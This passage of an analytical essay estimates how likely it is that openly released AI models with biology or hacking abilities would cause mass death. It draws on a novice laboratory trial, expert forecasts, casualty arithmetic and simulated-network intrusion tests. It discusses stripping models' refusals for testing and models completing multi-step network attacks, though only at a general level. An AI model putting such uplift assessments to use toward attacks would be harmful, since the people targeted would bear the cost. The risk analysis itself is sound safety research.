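A question on the researchers' LessWrong post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that models could rediscover missing knowledge. A model capable of original biology research might be able to reconstruct a technique its developer had removed. Filtering would have the same problem. GRAM and filtering may therefore work best on models that can help a novice follow known steps, and less well on stronger models that could help an expert find new ones.

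## Estimating whether the capability would lead to mass death

A developer may filter a model's training data, test it thoroughly, and still find that it could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer would then know that the model has this ability, but would not know *a*, the chance that somebody uses the published model to cause a catastrophe. That chance also depends on things that tests of the model don't measure: how many people want to kill on such a scale, how skilled they are in the laboratory, how the disease spreads and how quickly governments respond.

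### The steps between a test score and a catastrophe

A dangerous ability leads to mass death only if several things happen in turn. Open release affects some of them much more than others.

| Step | What has to happen | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to kill on a huge scale and starts work | Perhaps a little, if more people try because they know a capable model is available |
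| Access | That person gets the model's full help | A great deal, because no company can watch or ban the user |
| Real help | The model makes success likelier than a search engine would | Somewhat, because users can fine-tune the model and work with it undisturbed for months |
| Execution | The weapon works, or the attack gets into a real network, before anyone stops it | Mostly indirectly, because the developer can no longer alert the police |
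| Spread | The disease passes between people, or the attack between systems | Very little in biology; more in hacking, where a model can carry on the attack itself |
| Failure of defences | Doctors, engineers and governments don't contain the harm in time | It could go either way, because defenders get the model too |

The chance of catastrophe is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by the chance of getting through each later step. A model can therefore score very well on a test of one step but add little danger if another step remains almost impossible. But improvements also multiply, so if open release lets ten times as many attackers get help, and that help makes each five times as likely to succeed, the danger is fifty times as great.

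Sceptics have long stressed the steps that come after getting the information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models of the time gave no meaningful help in planning a biological attack beyond what the internet already offered, and that information does no harm until someone makes, tests and releases something. The first conclusion is now old, and it may have underrated how much easier information is to use once a model has put it together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio contrasts asking a model with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The second conclusion still holds for any model that can only give advice.

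*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without a state or a terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimated how many people have various kinds of training, what share could make a virus, what share could prepare an attack without being stopped, how many of those would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without further help from AI.

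The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate. A public database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti judged that about two cases in thirty years involved science graduates who might have chosen a contagious disease if they had been able to make one. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. The public record probably misses attempts. It contains about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, some thirty times the recorded rate.

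He estimated that each year about three in ten million capable biologists, and about three in 100 million capable science graduates, would try to turn a virus into a weapon. The top of his range for each group is a hundred times the bottom, and AI developers can do little to narrow that range.

### The trial with novices

Researchers can test whether a model gives real help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory up to that time. The researchers paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched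 off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

Nobody taught the participants any technique. They received a goal for each of five tasks and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three of the tasks are the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed for much higher success rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the actual success rate without AI, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result rules out a dramatic effect but is compatible with a moderate one.

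Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of them kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

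The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. People who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

If the estimate of 1.42 is right and applies to everyone's success in the laboratory, the yearly chance of an epidemic in Righetti's chain rises from 0.15% to about 0.21%. At the top of the estimate's interval, it rises to 0.39%. Either would be a real increase in danger, but far smaller than the one people fear from a model that turns novices into competent virologists.

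These figures apply to mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back, and Anthropic has since judged that Opus 5.5 could significantly help people with basic training. Users have also had more practice with AI since then. The participants had four hours of instruction in using AI and could not study the tasks outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could take a year, hire help, or fine-tune an open-weight model on biology.

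Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything, hide their work, or combine the tasks into one project. This probably raised the success rate in both groups, but its effect on the ratio between them is hard to guess. AI might matter more when there are more obstacles, or less if advice can't remove them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

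### What specialists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. More than three quarters of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The institute asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then repeated the question for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026, and added protective measures to some of them.

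| What the specialists were to assume | Their median chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but the leading models are closed and protected against jailbreaks, and companies must check DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

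The last two rows are the closest thing to a published estimate of how much of the danger depends on release. The specialists thought that keeping models closed and checking DNA orders would together remove almost all the added risk. But the 0.4% estimate assumes both measures, so the fall of 0.85 points is not the effect of closing the weights alone. If the checks on DNA orders account for most of that fall, a government could publish the models, enforce the checks and still avoid most of the danger.

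The second and third rows seem inconsistent. It should be more dangerous for half of all non-experts to be able to make influenza than for AI to do well on a written test, yet the median is slightly lower for the influenza scenario, at 1.25% against 1.5%. Perhaps the specialists took a high test score as a sign that AI would soon be good at everything else in biology. Or perhaps nobody can distinguish between risks that close together, in which case the figures are reliable only as an indication that the danger would rise several times over.

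Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to match the best team on the written test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then puts the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.5%. A few months later, Hong and colleagues gave novices o3 with its filters off and found at most a modest benefit. Their trial is a good reason to doubt that a high score on the written test makes an epidemic five times as likely, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 1.25% estimate, which is for a scenario that assumes non-experts can do the physical work.

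For his own forecast, Righetti similarly assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and also helped them plan an attack. The number of people capable of such an attack then rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considered less likely to try than biologists, many of whom could already do it. He estimates that yearly deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000, or to 52,000 if AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus.

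Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work gave a median of 8,000 deaths a year instead of 14,000. The three estimates are careful, but their agreement is less reassuring than it seems because they are not independent. People in this field keep consulting one another. Righetti used answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and is also a senior author of the trial with novices.

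### Where 100,000 deaths a year comes from

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year is much higher. It compares publishing dangerous models with keeping them behind good safeguards, so it measures only the danger that depends on release.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* bases its estimate of 100,000 deaths a year partly on COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million people. It estimates that open-weight models of this kind would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An added chance of 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of the total. Reaching 100,000 requires either an added chance of about 0.33% a year, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more", or pandemics that are deadlier on average than COVID-19. If the added chance is exactly 0.1%, the average pandemic would have to kill 100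 million people.

Greenblatt probably had some of both in mind. He notes that pandemics vary enormously in size, so a few very large ones account for much of the average. He also thinks one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to do. He says his figure is similar to what experts in the field believe, though it depends a lot on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

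Other people's numbers can go into the same multiplication:

| Source of the added chance | Added chance per year | Average deaths in an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, taken literally | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Greenblatt, adjusted to reach his total | 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| The specialists' gap between no protection and both protections | 0.85% | 12 million | about 100,000 |
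| Righetti's scenario of help in the laboratory and with planning | 0.9% | 2.5 million | about 22,500 |
| Righetti's chain with the novice trial's estimate of 1.42 | 0.06% | 2.5 million | about 1,600 |

The specialists did not say how far above 100,000 an epidemic's death toll would go, so the 12 million in the third row is only the toll needed to match Greenblatt's total. That is less than half the toll of COVID-19, so his total looks plausible if half of all non-experts really could make influenza. Righetti's average of 2.5 million is much lower because he draws on the history of epidemics, most of which were far smaller than COVID-19.

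Righetti estimates 12,000 added deaths a year, about half the 22,500 in the table. His figure appears to be based on the median of his simulations rather than the mean, which is much higher when a few simulations end in enormous pandemics. His range for the scenario with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of several uncertain numbers usually do, the mean is about 60,000, or about 50,000 more than without AI. Greenblatt's published figure is eight times Righetti's, but may be only twice as high if Righetti's mean is used.

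The last row is lower for a different reason. Greenblatt's estimate applies to a model that significantly helps amateurs, and the trial is evidence about whether the models of 2025 did. Greenblatt guessed there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used skilfully, was already above that level. The trial should lower that guess, but it is almost no evidence about how many people would die if someone published a model above that level.

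A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of humanity a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year today. An extra 100,000 deaths a year would raise that toll by about 4%. Over a century, the increase would be hard to notice in the statistics, even though few companies' products have ever caused so many deaths.

### Ten million deaths or a tenth of humanity

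Expected deaths are not enough to determine whether a model poses a risk of civilisational catastrophe, because very different dangers can have the same average. Suppose an open release adds a 0.33% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. Alternatively, suppose it adds a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that has a 90% chance of killing 30 million people and a 10% chance of killing 800 million. Both cases average roughly 100,000 deaths a year.

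The third row of the next table is based on Righetti's scenario, with the added assumption that one epidemic in 20 would kill ten million people and one in 1,000 would kill 800 million. His report doesn't give those shares, but they are consistent with his average.

| What the release adds | Chance over ten years of at least 10 million deaths | Chance over ten years of at least 800 million deaths |
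|---|---|---|
| 0.33% a year; every pandemic kills 30 million | 3.3% | None |
| 0.1% a year; one pandemic in ten kills 800 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9% a year; mostly smaller epidemics | 0.45% | 0.009% |

The regulator in the earlier examples acts on any chance of catastrophe above 0.1% in ten years. If ten million deaths count as a catastrophe, all three versions are well over that limit, and a model of this kind should not be public. If a catastrophe has to kill a tenth of humanity, the first version poses no such risk, the second is exactly at the limit, and the third is far below it. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate may therefore still deny that the model threatens civilisation.

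There is only weak evidence about the largest pandemics. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered disease would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median specialist in biological risk gave 3%. Spread evenly, these estimates are about 0.1% and 0.4% per decade, and they cover every source, with or without AI. To add 0.1 percentage points per decade by itself, an open-weight model would have to double the superforecasters' estimate.

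This is possible. The specialists in the later survey thought some AI abilities would make large epidemics about five times as likely. If the very worst pandemics also became five times as likely, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.1% per decade would become 0.5%, and the increase would be four times the regulator's limit. But a model that teaches novices to copy known viruses would probably add more to the risk of epidemics that kill thousands or millions than to the risk of pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity. Killing that many people might require a new virus, and a model that could help design one would be a different, more dangerous model.

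Historical estimates also depend a lot on rare, very large epidemics. Righetti tried several ways of estimating the death toll of an average epidemic, and most gave between 1 and 4.5 million. The averages fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million without the epidemics that killed more than 100 million people. The specialists he surveyed thought deliberate epidemics of that size much less likely than the historical record implies. Their judgement deserves some weight, but forecasters disagree more about larger disasters. In the tournament, specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of about four for engineered diseases that kill a tenth of humanity, and by a factor of a hundred for those that cause extinction.

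Some published estimates are higher only because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts the figure for weapons and other means of mass harm at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. An attack on banks that cost that much would qualify even if nobody died, so the 12% is of very little use for estimating *a*.

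### From simulated networks to real ones

For cyberattacks, testers can observe more of the chain, because a model can attempt the attack itself. Britain's AI Security Institute tests this on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones, which represents a company's internal network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, in which the model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy sensitive data out of a protected database. The testers group the steps into nine milestones and give credit for each one, so they can see how far a model gets even when it fails. In the runs that the study reuses, each model made five attempts, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model's result therefore depends partly on how much computing its user can afford.

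GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt against Zero Energy, the institute's well-defended network. That test is much closer to a real attack than a written biology test is to a real epidemic. If someone openly released a model as capable as Astra, there would be little reason to hope that attackers would fail for lack of skill.

Simulated networks still leave out much of what an attacker would face in a real organisation. Staff may notice odd behaviour, pull out cables and call for help, and an attacker who fails may not get another chance. Real networks also contain old equipment and forgotten arrangements, which can help or confuse an intruder. Most importantly, the model succeeds in The Last Ones by stealing data, which can ruin a company but doesn't stop the water supply.

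Past attacks give an idea of how much harm cyberattacks have done so far. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, largely by operating switches by hand. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, as estimated by the American government. That is ten times the sum in California's law, though much of it was lost business rather than property damage. The total was still far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and even further from a threat to civilisation.

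To keep power, water and food supplies down long enough to kill a tenth of humanity, attackers would probably need to destroy machinery that takes a long time to replace, because engineers can reinstall software in days. They would also have to keep breaking systems faster than people repaired them.

The risk depends heavily on whether systems fail separately or together. Suppose there are 20 large regional power grids, each with a 10% chance that an attacker disables it for months. If the grids fail independently, the chance that at least half go down is about one in 140,000. If they all depend on the same faulty component, and an attacker has a 10% chance of exploiting it, the chance that all 20 go down is 10%. A model that finds flaws in widely used software is therefore more worrying than one that is only good at breaking into companies one at a time. However, the makers of that software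 can use the same model to find the flaws first. Zhang notes that attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them, and cites a poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

Most attackers also have little reason to want such a disaster. Criminals want ransoms, most governments want secrets or a military advantage, and few of them would gain from a collapse that included their own banks and food supplies. Hacking might still lead to mass death by starting a war, for example if a government mistook an attack on its missile-warning system for the start of a nuclear strike. Nuclear weapons would then cause most of the deaths, and the estimate would depend on how governments behave in a crisis, which researchers can't test on a simulated network.

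### The evidence that would change the estimates most

The most informative near-term experiment would be to repeat the novice trial using a current open-weight model with its refusals removed. Researchers would need about 640 people, four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6%, the rate without AI. A 1.4-fold increase would support the view that a lack of advice is not the main obstacle. If AI instead raised the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11%, as in Righetti's scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be closer to 1% than to 0.2%.

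Evidence about checks on DNA orders could move the estimates almost as much, in the other direction. The specialists thought that such checks, together with closed and well-protected models, would bring the risk nearly back to its original level. The case against publishing a model that helps novices would be weaker if authorised testers found that DNA companies reliably caught suspicious orders, but keeping the weights private would matter much more if the testers could easily get such orders filled.

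A confirmed attempt would matter more than either. Righetti's figures imply that, without AI, attempts to use a virus by lone attackers able to make one happen about once a century. If police found two such people within five years, that rate would almost certainly be far too low, and every estimate based on it would have to rise. Companies with closed models have some of the relevant evidence because they can see who asks for this kind of help and how persistently, and intelligence agencies may know more. Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 showed that some users had done work that could support biological weapons, but not how many of them meant to kill anyone.

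None of this would settle how likely the very largest pandemics are, which is the relevant question if a catastrophe is defined as killing at least a tenth of humanity. The most relevant evidence that they are likely would be a finding that a model could help a specialist design a virus worse than the known ones, which is the ability Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes. A proven ability to produce and distribute vaccines within weeks would be strong evidence that they are unlikely.

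Further tests of whether models can hack into a simulated company would add little evidence, because the best models already succeed every time. A more informative test would let a model attack a disused power station or waterworks while experienced staff defended it, and measure how long they took to get it running again. An outage that spread through a shared component to several countries and lasted for weeks would be the strongest evidence that hacking alone could threaten civilisation.
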